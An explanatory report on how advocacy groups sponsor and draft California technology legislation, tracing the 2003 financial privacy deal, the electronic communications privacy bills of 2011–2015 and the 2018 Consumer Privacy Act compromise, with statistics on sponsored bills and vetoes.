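# Advocacy groups drafting California technology law: SB 1047 compared with the Consumer Privacy Act and other precedents

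## How an outside group gets a law passed in California

In California, people outside government can write a bill and find a legislator to introduce it, or they can write a statute and, with enough signatures, put it to a statewide vote. Several of the state's best-known technology laws began in one of these ways. The Legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 after its backers offered to withdraw a privacy measure from that year's ballot if the Act passed. SB 1047, an AI safety bill sponsored by an advocacy group, passed both houses in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

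Outside groups write a large share of California's bills, and those bills pass considerably more often than others do. The veto of such a bill therefore needs more explanation than its passage.

### Sponsors and authors

Californians use "sponsor" differently from almost everyone in Washington. In Congress, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill. In Sacramento, that legislator is called the author, and the sponsor is whoever brought the author the idea or the language, as the lobbyist Chris Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. The sponsor can be a company, a union, a charity, a state agency or a single person. If the idea was the legislator's own, people in the Capitol call the bill "author-sponsored", a term in the glossary of Capitol Weekly, a Sacramento news outlet.

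Only a legislator can introduce a bill or vote on it, and the legislator who introduces it, called its author, decides which amendments to accept. The sponsor has no formal power, not even a veto over changes to its own text, but it does much of the work on the bill. In *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, LeBov and Micheli (2023) tell fellow lobbyists that a sponsor becomes in effect "an adjunct of the legislator and their staff". KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in 2015 that sponsors write the talking points and lead the testimony. They also collect letters of support, answer the opposition's objections and keep track of likely votes. Legislators' offices are small and each carries many bills at once, so an author can easily come to depend on the sponsor for the details of a technical bill.

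A supporter does far less than a sponsor. It sends the committee a letter, perhaps has someone state its name and position at the hearing, and carries no responsibility if the bill fails. A lobbyist is a paid advocate who may work for the sponsor, a supporter or an opponent. The distinction between sponsors and supporters matters when counting coalitions, because a bill may have three sponsors and a hundred supporters, and the bill's author will negotiate with the sponsors.

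### From proposed text to the governor's desk

A sponsor has the most control over a bill's text before a legislator introduces it. The group may bring a full draft or a page of ideas, which lawyers at the Office of Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's own law office, turn into a bill. These lawyers also draft "unbacked" bills, which have no author yet and which a group can take from office to office until a legislator agrees to carry one. According to KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups*, taxpayers pay for this work and almost nobody outside Sacramento knows about it. The office's lawyers refused to tell reporters how many unbacked bills they had drafted in the 2013–14 session, and for which members, citing exemptions in the state's two open-records laws, according to KQED's *Details Fuzzy on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential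 Groups*. The earliest stage of outside drafting is therefore the hardest to study, though it is probably the most important one for the text.

Clerks call introducing a bill putting it "across the desk." The bill receives a number, goes to the printer and becomes a public document, and every later amendment crosses the same desk, according to the California State Assembly's *Glossary of Legislative Terms*. After introduction, the sponsor can change the text only through the author, and opponents can read each change.

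The house's Rules Committee then assigns the bill to one or more policy committees. A technology bill that creates a new ground for lawsuits often goes to two, one for privacy or technology and one for the courts. Committee staff write an analysis of the bill, usually naming the sponsor and listing the groups for and against. The hearing tends to be short, and most of the bargaining takes place in the weeks before it. A chair who dislikes a provision can tell the author which amendments are needed for a favorable recommendation. The author will normally ask the sponsor which amendments it would accept. A sponsor that objects to the amendments can threaten to withdraw its support, which embarrasses the author but does not stop the bill.

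Bills that cost the state money then go to an appropriations committee in each house, where the sponsor loses most of its influence. The committees place bills on the suspense file if staff expect them to cost more than $50,000 from the general fund or $150,000 from a special fund, according to a CalMatters story republished by the Santa Barbara Independent. Politically awkward bills sometimes go on the file too, whatever they cost. Twice a year, each committee goes through its file in a single rapid hearing, and together the two committees decide hundreds of bills. The chair announces which bills advance, which advance with amendments, and which are held. Vote counts are read out only for the bills that pass. A sponsor can lobby the chair and the legislative leaders beforehand, but there is no debate at the hearing, and the sponsor often gets no reason for the decision.

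California bills usually fail quietly, and the suspense file is one example. Local News Matters' *Disappearing bills* (2024), another republication of the CalMatters analysis, reports that only 25 of the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session failed because a majority of lawmakers voted no. Most of the others missed a deadline because somebody had declined to move them. A veto comes with the governor's written reasons, but a death in committee may leave no written explanation. It is therefore hard to say what killed a given bill, which is a reason to treat claims about a sponsor's strength with some care.

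A bill that survives needs 41 of the 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of the 40 in the Senate, or two-thirds of each house to take effect immediately as an urgency measure. After passing one house, it goes through the same committees and fiscal hearing in the other, which gives the sponsor another chance to repair the text and opponents another chance to weaken it. If the second house amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes. If they cannot agree, three members from each house can meet as a conference committee to seek a compromise, which both houses then vote on, as CALBO's *Overview of Legislative Process* sets out. Since voters passed Proposition 54 in 2016, legislators have had to publish the final text at least 72 hours before the last vote, which in practice ends the drafting.

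The governor can sign an ordinary bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature, but cannot edit it. A sponsor that wants to meet the governor's objections must therefore learn of them in July or August, while the author can still amend the bill, and governors do not always state them by then. After the final vote, the sponsor can only campaign for a signature. The governor has until September 30 to decide on bills passed at the end of an election-year session. If the governor signs, the Secretary of State gives the act a chapter number, and it usually takes effect the following January 1.

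### The initiative route

California's constitution has allowed citizens to propose laws directly since 1911. A ballot initiative doesn't need a legislator to author it, a committee's approval or the governor's signature. The group that writes the measure, whose representatives are legally called proponents, controls the text until the vote.

The proponents of a ballot initiative file its text with the attorney general and pay a $2,000 fee. The public can comment for 30 days, and the proponents can amend the text in response as long as the changes stay close to the original subject. The attorney general then writes an official title and summary, state analysts estimate the cost, and the proponents have 180 days to collect signatures. A statute needs valid signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8%. Because the requirement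 depends on turnout, the number for a statute was 365,880 on the 2018 ballot, after very low turnout in 2014, then rose to 623,212 for 2020 and 2022 and fell to 546,651 for 2024 and 2026. Campaigns collect well over the minimum because many signatures turn out to be invalid, and most campaigns pay people to gather them. Getting on the ballot commonly costs several million dollars before any spending on the election itself, so this route mostly serves groups with a rich donor or a large membership.

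County officials check a random sample of the signatures. If the sample indicates more than 110% of the required number of valid signatures, the measure is eligible for the ballot, and if it indicates less than 95%, the measure fails. If the result is in between, officials check every signature. A measure on the ballot becomes law if a simple majority of voters approves it.

Industries fear initiatives because they are hard to change once passed. Under Article II of the California constitution, the Legislature cannot amend or repeal a statute that voters have approved unless voters approve the change too or the statute itself permits it. Many modern initiatives do permit it, on conditions their proponents write, such as requiring that an amendment further the measure's purposes or pass by more than a simple majority. A company that could lobby the Legislature to fix an ordinary statute the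 next year may need another statewide campaign to change an initiative statute. This rigidity can also hurt the proponents if they have made a drafting mistake or the technology changes.

Both sides therefore often have reason to settle for an ordinary bill. The proponents avoid the cost and risk of an election, their opponents avoid the cost of fighting one, and legislators get a law that they can amend later. Such deals were harder to make until 2015, because proponents could withdraw a measure only before they submitted their petitions. By the time they had shown that they had enough signatures, they could no longer offer to withdraw the measure in exchange for a bill.

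SB 1253, a 2014 bill by Darrell Steinberg, then the leader of the state Senate, changed this by letting proponents withdraw an initiative at any time until the Secretary of State certifies it for the ballot. Certification comes 131 days before the election, which means late June for a November vote. The bill also created the 30-day comment period, extended the signature-gathering period from 150 days to 180, and required the Legislature to hold a hearing once a campaign has a quarter of the signatures it needs.

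This created a window of several weeks in which a measure has enough signatures to qualify and its proponents can still withdraw it. Ballot leverage in the strict sense, the power to bargain with a credible threat of going to the voters, works best in that window. A cautious proponent will not withdraw in return for a promise, so the Legislature has to pass the agreed bill, and the governor has to sign it, before the June deadline. This schedule is very fast for California, and the bill skips much of the slow bargaining in committee. The governor also has to decide whether to sign knowing that a veto would send the original measure to the ballot.

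### How often sponsored bills pass

In 2010, Karen de Sá of the *San Jose Mercury News* made the first large count of sponsored bills, covering the 2007–08 session. She found more than 1,800 bills with an outside sponsor, according to a passage quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Mercury News updates "sponsored bills" investigation* (2010). They were about 39% of all bills but 60% of those that became law, so a sponsored bill was about 2.3 times as likely to pass as an unsponsored one. According to the same article, some Capitol reporters grumbled that the series revealed little they did not already know, although no one had previously published how common the practice was.

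For *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), Mary Kroeger, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina, took sponsors' names from the committee analyses of bills between 1993 and 2014. She found that 40% of the bills introduced listed an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of those that became law. These figures almost exactly match the *Mercury News* result, though she used a different method and covered eleven sessions instead of one. She has since written a book on the subject, *Ghostwriting Legislation* (2026).

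To test whether sponsored bills pass more often only because they differ from other bills in other ways, Kroeger matched them with unsponsored bills that were similar in length, urgency, number of legislative cosponsors, whether they had local effects, and whether the bill's author belonged to the majority party. The sponsored bills were still about 40 percentage points more likely to become law. But many of them came from state agencies and local governments, whose bills tend to be technical and meet little resistance. For bills with at least one sponsor of another kind, such as a company or an advocacy group, the advantage was about 21 points. That figure is the better comparison for bills written by privacy and AI safety groups.

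Even the 21 points probably overstate the effect of sponsorship itself, because matching can only remove measured differences. Groups choose when to act, look for legislators who can get a bill through, and are unlikely to spend a year working on a bill they think is hopeless, so some of the advantage must come from that selection.

Kroeger also looked at whether a bill had any listed support or opposition, using 2,700 Assembly bills from 2011–12. Bills with a listed sponsor had nearly six times the odds of passage, bills with listed support had nearly four times the odds, and bills with listed opposition had about a third of the odds. Each of these associations held after accounting for the others, so a sponsor seems to add something that letters of support do not. These variables only record whether anyone wrote in, so a letter from a small trade group counts the same as a campaign by the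 largest companies in the state, which is a serious limitation for technology bills. Only 69 of the 8,534 Assembly bills in the wider 2009–2014 sample were classified as technology bills.

*Interest groups often write legislation*, a 2013 *Sacramento Bee* review republished by Lake Tahoe News, found that no rule requires sponsors to be disclosed and that committees are inconsistent about doing so. Dan Schnur, then at the University of Southern California, told the paper that legislators would trumpet the backing of firefighters or nurses, but "if it's tobacco companies, probably less so." Kroeger's evidence suggests that even unpopular sponsors were disclosed, at least in earlier years. She found R.J. Reynolds Tobacco listed as the sponsor of a bill in the 2001–02 session, and the fictitious companies from an undercover FBI sting in the late 1980s listed as sponsors of the bills the agents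 had written. She also tested whether hidden sponsors could change her results by counting random samples of failed bills with no listed sponsor as sponsored. The link between sponsorship and passage disappeared only when she reclassified half of them.

Legislators may have disclosed sponsors less often after the 2010 articles. KQED found sponsors listed on only 716 of some 4,800 bills in 2013–14, or 15%, and one legislator's chief of staff told its reporters that the Capitol had learned to stop naming them. Of the bills that did list a sponsor in that session, 67% became law, compared with 43% of all bills, according to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*. If legislators had begun to hide their less popular sponsors, the 67% overstates how often sponsored bills passed. KQED also took the figure as a sign that the odds had improved since 2007–08, when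 it said 60% of sponsored bills passed. It appears to have misread the *Mercury News*, whose 60% was the share of new laws that had sponsors, not the share of sponsored bills that became law.

### Vetoes and overrides

Nobody seems to have published veto rates for sponsored bills separately, so the general rate has to serve. Jerry Brown vetoed 201 of the 1,217 bills that reached him in 2018, his last year as governor, or 16.5%. For Gavin Newsom, who followed him, the counts come from Micheli (2025), in *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?*:

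| Year | Bills sent to the governor | Vetoed | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,042 | 172 | 16.5% |
| 2020 | 428 | 56 | 13.1% |
| 2021 | 836 | 66 | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |

Micheli's series ends there, with 14% of bills vetoed over the seven years. In 2026, Newsom's final year, legislators sent him 1,160 bills, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026). KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills* gives a higher figure for 2024, with 183 vetoes, or 18%. That percentage is correct only if one divides the vetoes by the roughly 1,000 bills he signed instead of by all the bills he received.

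Newsom's veto rate is unremarkable by California standards. Micheli (2025) reports in *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* that the average over 42 years is 17.4%, with single years ranging from just over 1% under Brown in his first period as governor to 35% under Arnold Schwarzenegger. Newsom's rate in 2024, when SB 1047 reached his desk, was close to his usual one, so a general rise in vetoes that autumn cannot explain why he vetoed the bill. Far more bills fail in the Legislature than are vetoed. In 2023 and 2024 together, Newsom vetoed 345 bills, while about seven times as many died before they reached him.

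The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats have held that many seats for most of the past decade but have not overridden a governor of their own party, and the last successful override was around 1980. A sponsor whose bill is vetoed has to find a legislator to author a new bill the following year or start collecting signatures for a ballot initiative.

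## 2003 to 2015: Two early privacy laws written with outside groups

By 2015, privacy groups in California had won laws both by pursuing a ballot initiative and by sponsoring bills. In 2003, a coalition collected signatures for an initiative until banks and insurers dropped their opposition to a financial privacy bill. Between 2011 and 2015, civil liberties groups sponsored four bills on police access to digital data, all carried by the same senator. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed the first three and signed the fourth.

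### Speier's bills and the petition of 2003

Congress set national privacy rules for banks, insurers and brokerages in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Jackie Speier, a Democratic state senator, thought the act favored the financial companies too heavily, as she told an interviewer in *Senator Speier, Take a Bow* (2003). Her stricter bill for California died in the Assembly in September 2001, according to a newspaper timeline republished by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. In 2002 the bill, by then SB 773, fell three votes short of the 41 it needed to pass the Assembly. Banks and insurers had lobbied intensely against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial Privacy Bill Signed* (2003).

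Speier then turned to cities and counties, urging them to pass their own privacy ordinances. She also joined forces with Chris Larsen, chief executive of the online lender E-Loan, who wanted to put the question to voters. Larsen argued that privacy protections would help business by reassuring customers, according to another article on Consumer Watchdog's site.

Accounts of how much Larsen spent differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Consumer Privacy Bill Is Urged* puts it at nearly $1 million, while an article republished by Consumer Watchdog says he spent $700,000 gathering signatures. SomaliScan's *Californians for Privacy Now*, a compilation of campaign contributions, lists $1 million from Larsen in June 2002. A second SomaliScan entry adds $300,000 in July 2003, with smaller payments from E-Loan throughout that summer. ThinkAdvisor's *AARP Backs California Privacy Ballot Measure* (2003) reports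 that Larsen's coalition accused the financial industry of spending $20 million to defeat stronger privacy bills, many times the highest of these totals.

If the June 2002 date is right, the money alone did not persuade the Assembly, because SB 773 failed at the end of that summer's session. CU Times' *Financial Privacy Law Killed in California* (2002) reported soon after that Larsen had put $1 million into the campaign and was promising a measure for 2004. In 2003 he also had signatures. The coalition, Californians for Privacy Now, needed 373,816. It had about 200,000 by mid-June and claimed 550,000 valid ones by the end of July, according to Insurance Journal (2003). Its members included Consumers Union, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and AARP, the large organization for older Americans.

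Speier's new bill, SB 1, had passed the Senate in March but kept failing in the Assembly's banking committee. Some business groups were moving toward support by June, when ThinkAdvisor reported that the state's association of health underwriters backed the bill. These groups may have preferred it to the initiative, which would have required financial companies to get a customer's approval before sharing data with anyone, including their own affiliates.

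### Five days in August

August 20 was the last day to file the petitions for the March 2004 ballot. At the time, proponents could not withdraw an initiative after filing, so Larsen kept the signed petitions and offered not to file them. Speier, industry representatives and members of the coalition's steering committee met to negotiate the text, according to a coalition statement on the Consumer Reports website. On August 14 they announced a deal. The companies would stop opposing SB 1, Governor Gray Davis promised to sign it, and Larsen gave the Legislature until August 19 to pass it.

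Both houses passed the bill on the last day, CU Times reported in *California Legislature Passes Tough Privacy Bill* (2003). According to the Tri-Valley Herald, Republicans joined Democrats in voting for it after the industry dropped its opposition and Speier accepted modest amendments. Davis signed the bill on August 27. A law library's record of the initiative, *Consumer Information Privacy. Initiative Statute* (2003), lists it as failing to qualify, though by then the coalition had more than 600,000 signatures.

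The companies had good reason to fear an election. Voters in North Dakota had approved a similar measure the year before with 72% of the vote, despite heavy advertising against it, according to the ACLU's *California Privacy Act a Key Victory in Ongoing Financial Privacy Battle*. In a memo on the new act, the law firm WilmerHale (2003) judged that the initiative and a federal court ruling that July, in a lawsuit over the local ordinances, had together given both sides a reason to compromise.

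In return for dropping their opposition, the banks got a weaker rule on sharing customer information with affiliates, the other companies in the same corporate group. SB 1 lets a bank share a customer's information with unrelated companies only if the customer has expressly agreed (opt-in). For certain affiliates, the bank may share it unless the customer objects (opt-out). This concession is valuable to a large financial group with an insurer and a brokerage, because many customers will never respond either way. The banks also got an ordinary statute, which would be easier to amend than an initiative.

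Consumer Watchdog, then called the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights, wanted the coalition to go ahead with the vote. "If this proposal was not half a loaf, the industry wouldn't swallow it," its spokesman Jerry Flanagan said in Consumer Watchdog's *FTCR*. He had a point, because the people who signed the petition had asked for a vote on a stricter measure, and a small group of negotiators traded it away on their behalf.

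The industry soon won more in Washington, where Congress amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports, in December 2003. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *PRC Applauds Court Decision Upholding California's SB 1 on Financial Privacy*, the amendments were aimed at overriding California's new act before it took effect in July 2004. Financial companies sued to block the act and lost in the trial court. On appeal, in American Bankers Association v. Gould (2005), a federal court held that the credit-reporting law displaced the act's rule on affiliates where that rule covered the kind of information used in credit reports. The opt-in rule for unrelated companies stayed in force.

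Winning at the polls would not have prevented this, because federal law overrides a state statute whether legislators or voters passed it. The initiative's stricter rule on affiliates would have been subject to the same federal law, so the coalition probably gave up less in August 2003 than Flanagan thought.

### Three vetoes on digital searches

The second law, the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2015 (SB 178), generally requires police and other government agencies to get a warrant before they search a phone or demand someone's data from an online company. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the bill's sponsors were EFF, the ACLU of Northern California and the California Newspaper Publishers Association. The Senate's analyses of the bill left EFF off the list of sponsors, and the Assembly's left off the ACLU.

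Mark Leno, a Democratic senator from San Francisco, was the author of SB 178 and of the three vetoed bills before it:

| Bill | Sponsors | What would need a warrant | Final Senate vote | Governor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 914 (2011) | ACLU | Searching the phone of a person under arrest | 32–4 | Vetoed |
| SB 1434 (2012) | EFF, ACLU | Location information from a device | 33–3 | Vetoed |
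| SB 467 (2013) | EFF | The contents of stored emails and messages | 34–1 | Vetoed |
| SB 178 (2015) | EFF, ACLU of Northern California, newspaper publishers | All of these, and records about messages, such as who sent them and when | 34–4 | Signed |

Brown gave a different reason each time. SB 914 would have overturned a California Supreme Court decision that let officers search the phones of people they arrested, and Brown (2011) wrote that the courts were "better suited" to settle such questions. The sponsor could do little to address this objection, because it applied to any bill on the subject.

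In 2012 Governor Jerry Brown accepted that the law might need updating but was not convinced that SB 1434 struck the right balance between privacy and the needs of police. He signed a competing bill, AB 2055, which the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office had sponsored and nearly every law enforcement group in the state supported. EFF complained that AB 2055 allowed police to apply for a warrant before putting a GPS tracker on a car but did not require them to.

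Only the third veto identified a provision that the sponsors could have changed. SB 467 would have required police to notify the person under investigation within three days of accessing their messages, according to *California Governor Vetoes Electronic Communications Privacy Bill* by the law firm Hunton. Brown (2013) objected that the notice rules went beyond federal law and could impede investigations.

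Support in the Legislature does not explain why Brown vetoed SB 1434 and SB 467 but signed SB 178. SB 467 passed the Assembly 73–3, according to LegiScan's *Votes*, and SB 1434 passed it 63–11, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). SB 178 had the weakest result, 57–13. It needed 54 votes there because California's constitution requires two-thirds of each house to approve a new ground for excluding evidence from a criminal trial. Leno had a Republican senator, Joel Anderson, as joint author, which probably helped.

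### What changed before Brown signed

SB 178 was broader than any of the three bills Brown had vetoed, although sponsors usually return with a narrower bill after a veto. It kept a duty to notify the target of a search, but a judge could delay the notice for renewable periods of up to 90 days. In June 2015 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2015) still warned of costs from notice rules that exceeded federal requirements, the reason Brown gave for his 2013 veto.

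In 2014, however, the US Supreme Court held in Riley v. California that police need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, which removed the ground for the 2011 veto. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed how much data the National Security Agency was collecting about people's communications, and technology companies worried that customers would stop trusting them.

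Google, Apple and Facebook supported SB 178 from its introduction, and Microsoft and the California Chamber of Commerce were listed as supporters by September. The companies had practical reasons too. Google received more than 12,500 requests for data from American law enforcement in the first half of 2014, and only about a quarter were warrants, according to figures Leno's office gave the committee. Twitter complained that, because federal law was out of date, companies had to protect their users' rights themselves. SB 178 would give companies one clear rule, shield them from lawsuits when they complied with a valid warrant, and let them ask a court to void a defective one. Its main duties fell on government agencies. The newspapers had an interest in the bill because police could otherwise get information about reporters' confidential sources from the companies that stored it.

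Law enforcement groups were the main opponents. The district attorneys' association told the Senate in March that the bill would undermine efforts to stop child exploitation, force police to destroy evidence and violate the state constitution, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Bill Analysis* (2015). The sheriffs objected that the reporting requirements were burdensome. By June the police chiefs had joined them, arguing that the bill would end online undercover work, in which officers pose as children and receive messages from suspects.

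Leno and the sponsors changed the text on several of these points:

- The bill now stated that a person who sends a message to a government agency consents to the agency having it, which protected undercover work.
- The original bill barred any evidence that police obtained in violation of it. The final text let a defendant ask a judge to exclude such evidence.
- The June version let a court order police to destroy unrelated data as soon as feasible after finding it unrelated. The final version had them seal it, and a court could order its destruction only after the investigation and any related ones had ended. Prosecutors had warned that early destruction could deprive an innocent defendant of evidence.
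- Police could keep data that a company had volunteered for longer than 90 days if they needed it to investigate child pornography.

Leno amended the bill on August 28. Three days later, Hoffman (2015), the legislative director of the district attorneys' association, told him in a letter headed *SB 178* that the association was removing its opposition. The sheriffs did the same, according to the title of EFF's *California State Sheriff's Association Remove Opposition to S.B. 178 (CalECPA)* (2015). The union of San Diego's police officers endorsed the bill as it then stood. By September 8, the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2015) listed six opponents. Five were associations of rank-and-file officers, and none was a statewide group of prosecutors, sheriffs or police chiefs. The legislature held its final votes that day and the next, and Brown signed the bill on October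 8.

Brown did not have to explain his signature, so any account of why he changed his mind involves some guesswork. In *California Leads on Electronic Privacy. Other States Must Follow* (2015), Chris Conley, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, credited Snowden, the Supreme Court, the technology companies and the new willingness of police groups to negotiate. Conley was giving a sponsor's view, days after a win. The prosecutors' decision to drop their opposition seems the most important of these factors. Brown had sided with them in 2012, and in 2015 he signed a bill that still had notice rules but that they no longer opposed. It is much harder to say how far the amendments persuaded the prosecutors and how far Riley did, since the courts had partly rejected their position by then.

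### What each side could threaten or offer

Larsen's threat was easy to carry out. He had the signatures and needed only to file them, while his opponents would have had to pay for a statewide campaign that they might well lose. But the threat expired with the August 20 deadline, which the coalition let pass with only Governor Davis's promise, a week before he signed the bill. If Davis had broken his promise, the coalition would have missed the March ballot.

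The sponsors of SB 178 had no comparable leverage over the police. If a bill failed, officers carried on under the existing rules, so each veto suited their associations. The sponsors could offer amendments and bring the bill back, which they did. They could also offer Brown public support from some of the state's largest companies, which made it easier for him to sign a bill that police groups had fought for years.

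SB 178 drew that support because it restricted what the government could do with the companies' data. SB 1 had restricted the companies that held the data, and they fought it until they faced a public vote. The backers of the Consumer Privacy Act, which also regulated companies, used the petition strategy again in 2018.

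## 2017 to 2018: The California Consumer Privacy Act and the withdrawn ballot measure

San Francisco real estate developer Alastair Mactaggart paid for nearly all of the campaign that led to the California Consumer Privacy Act. His group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy initiative on the November 2018 ballot. The group withdrew the measure on June 28, 2018, the last day it could, after the Legislature had passed a substitute bill, AB 375, and Governor Jerry Brown had signed it. Chris Larsen had made a similar deal with the banks in 2003, but he had to let his filing deadline pass relying on a promise. SB 1253 later allowed proponents to keep their measure until the substitute bill became law.

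### The petition

Accounts of who started the campaign differ. Californians for Consumer Privacy's *A closer look at the proponents behind Prop 24*, published during a later campaign, names Mactaggart, Celine Mactaggart and Rick Arney as the group's founders in 2016. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, instead credits three friends, Mactaggart, Arney and Mary Stone Ross, whom its *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* calls "three obscure civilians". Ross was a former CIA analyst and former lawyer for the House Intelligence Committee, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*. She was president of the campaign and filed the initiative with Mactaggart, so the group's account seems incomplete.

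The two filed a first version with the attorney general on September 1, 2017, and a second, which they circulated, on October 12. In *The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018*, Mactaggart (2017) asked the attorney general to send all questions about the first version to two lawyers at Remcho, Johansen & Purcell, an Oakland firm. The firm probably helped write the text, though Mactaggart signed as its proponent.

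The campaign could start collecting signatures on December 18. IVN's *CA Consumer Privacy Act Submits 625,000 Signatures* (2018) reported that it had a quarter of the signatures it needed by February 6 and submitted 625,000 in early May. The group later put the number at 629,000. Only 58.5% of the signatures had to be valid, because the requirement for 2018 was unusually low. The same petition would almost certainly have failed two years later, when the requirement was higher.

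By June 28 the committee had raised $3.05 million, including $3 million from Mactaggart, and had spent $2.97 million. Its total spending came to about $4.75 per signature submitted. Few advocacy groups could find $3 million for a single bill, but a privacy law might cost Google or Amazon far more.

### The companies and Cambridge Analytica

The California Chamber of Commerce sponsored the opposing committee, the Committee to Protect California Jobs. Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and two car-industry groups gave it $200,000 each, according to Ballotpedia, and Amazon and Microsoft gave $195,000 each. By late June the committee had raised $2.15 million and spent $1.28 million. It had spent less than Mactaggart, presumably because campaigns against initiatives do most of their spending in the autumn.

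The committee argued that a California-only scheme would cut the state off from a global network and would mainly benefit trial lawyers, who could sue companies without proving harm to anyone. The provision allowing these lawsuits was the one the companies most wanted to remove.

In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on between 50 million and 87 million Facebook users. The data came from a quiz app that about 270,000 people had downloaded, which also collected information from their friends' profiles. Facebook had given the opposition committee its $200,000 on February 27. Mactaggart wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, calling on him to support the initiative or admit that Facebook sold its users' data. On April 11 Facebook announced that it would stop funding the committee and focus on "supporting reasonable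 privacy measures in California".

This was a limited change. Facebook did not endorse the initiative, the committee kept the money it already had, and the Internet Association, a trade group for Facebook, Google and other online companies, later opposed the substitute bill as well. The scandal probably mattered more through its effect on voters and legislators. It made the initiative more likely to pass, and it made a television campaign against privacy rights more embarrassing for a technology company to fund. The Legislature later named Cambridge Analytica in the findings of the new act.

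### Four subjects under one bill number

A new bill had little chance of passing both houses in the weeks before the June deadline, so the legislators used AB 375, which was already most of the way through the Legislature. The bill belonged to Ed Chau, a Democrat who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, and it had already covered three other subjects, according to the committee analyses in CalMatters' *AB 375* (2018) record.

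Chau introduced the bill in February 2017 to require police to get a warrant for utility customers' records, an extension of SB 178. In April he replaced that text with the repeal of an old rule that video arcades must keep brochures about game ratings. In this form the bill passed the Assembly 77–0 on the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial bills that members approve without debate. In June, when the bill was in the Senate, Chau replaced the text again, this time with a proposal to restore for Californians the federal privacy rules for internet providers that Congress had repealed that spring. People in Sacramento call this kind of replacement "gut and amend".

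The broadband version had about 40 listed supporters, including EFF, the ACLU, Consumers Union and the city of San Francisco. Its 26 listed opponents included AT&T, Verizon and the Chamber of Commerce. Two Senate committees approved it in July, but it then stayed in the Rules Committee. On September 15 senators voted 24–11 to withdraw it from the committee, but a day later it went to the inactive file at Senator Mike McGuire's request, according to LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018). The Senate never took a final vote on it that year.

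### The last week of June

In 2018 Chau worked with two Democratic senators, Robert Hertzberg and Bill Dodd, on a fourth version. They negotiated it with Mactaggart, according to an Associated Press report published by KPBS (2018). Assembly staff described the result as an agreement between the legislators and the proponent of the initiative, with changes to address industry concerns. The companies therefore seem to have influenced the text through the legislators without having to endorse it.

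On June 21 AB 375 came off the inactive file with its new text. A day later IIABCal's *Legislative Update* (2018), a newsletter for insurance agents, reported that Mactaggart had agreed to withdraw the initiative in favor of a "lighter version". It added that many people had expected voters to approve the original.

Legislators amended the bill again on June 25, the day the Secretary of State announced that the initiative had enough valid signatures. The initiative's proponents had until 5 p.m. on June 28 to withdraw it. Under Proposition 54's 72-hour rule, June 25 was also the last day legislators could amend the bill and still meet that deadline.

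The Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill on June 26, when it was too late to fix the errors its staff had found. One section referred to a subdivision that did not exist, and another repeated itself. The pricing rules both forbade and allowed a company to charge customers more for protecting their privacy. The committee passed the bill 5–0, with two members not voting, and senators acknowledged that it would need changes later. The errors remain in the enacted text, LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018), which also cites two sections, 1798.106 and 1798.109, that the act does not contain. These references may be left over from the initiative's numbering.

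According to IVN's *California Wave*, John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog said that if Brown did not sign the bill by Thursday, the proponents would go ahead with their campaign and his organization would strongly support them.

On Thursday, June 28, the Senate Appropriations Committee released the bill by 6 votes to 1, and the full Senate passed it 36–0. The Assembly's rules would have made it wait until June 30 to take up the Senate's amendments, so members suspended the rules by 54 votes to 22. The 22 had in effect voted to let the deadline pass, yet the bill passed 73–0 minutes later. Perhaps they objected to the haste, or wanted to register a protest without losing support from voters. The bill went to Brown at 1:30 p.m., he signed it, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative with a few hours to spare, as IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation* (2018) reported.

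The last section of AB 375 protected the legislators during those hours by providing that the act would take effect only if the proponents withdrew initiative 17-0039. The proponents could wait for the governor's signature before withdrawing it, and if they had then refused, the act would have been void.

The analyses name Common Sense Kids Action, the lobbying arm of a children's media charity, as AB 375's official sponsor, rather than Mactaggart or his group. The special rule for children's data reflects the sponsor's interests more clearly than any other part of the act. Anyone who studied the act through lists of sponsors, as Kroeger did with earlier bills, would miss Mactaggart's group, which brought the act about.

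The lists of supporters and opponents are just as misleading. The Assembly's final committee analysis listed five groups in favor of AB 375, one of them only if it was amended, and 31 against. By that measure, the bill was in a far worse position than in 2017, when it covered only internet providers and some 40 groups supported it. The comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as California legislation gets. The bill number, the author and many of the opponents were the same, and the main addition was a ballot measure that voters would probably have approved. However, the politics of privacy had also changed because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the start of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018.

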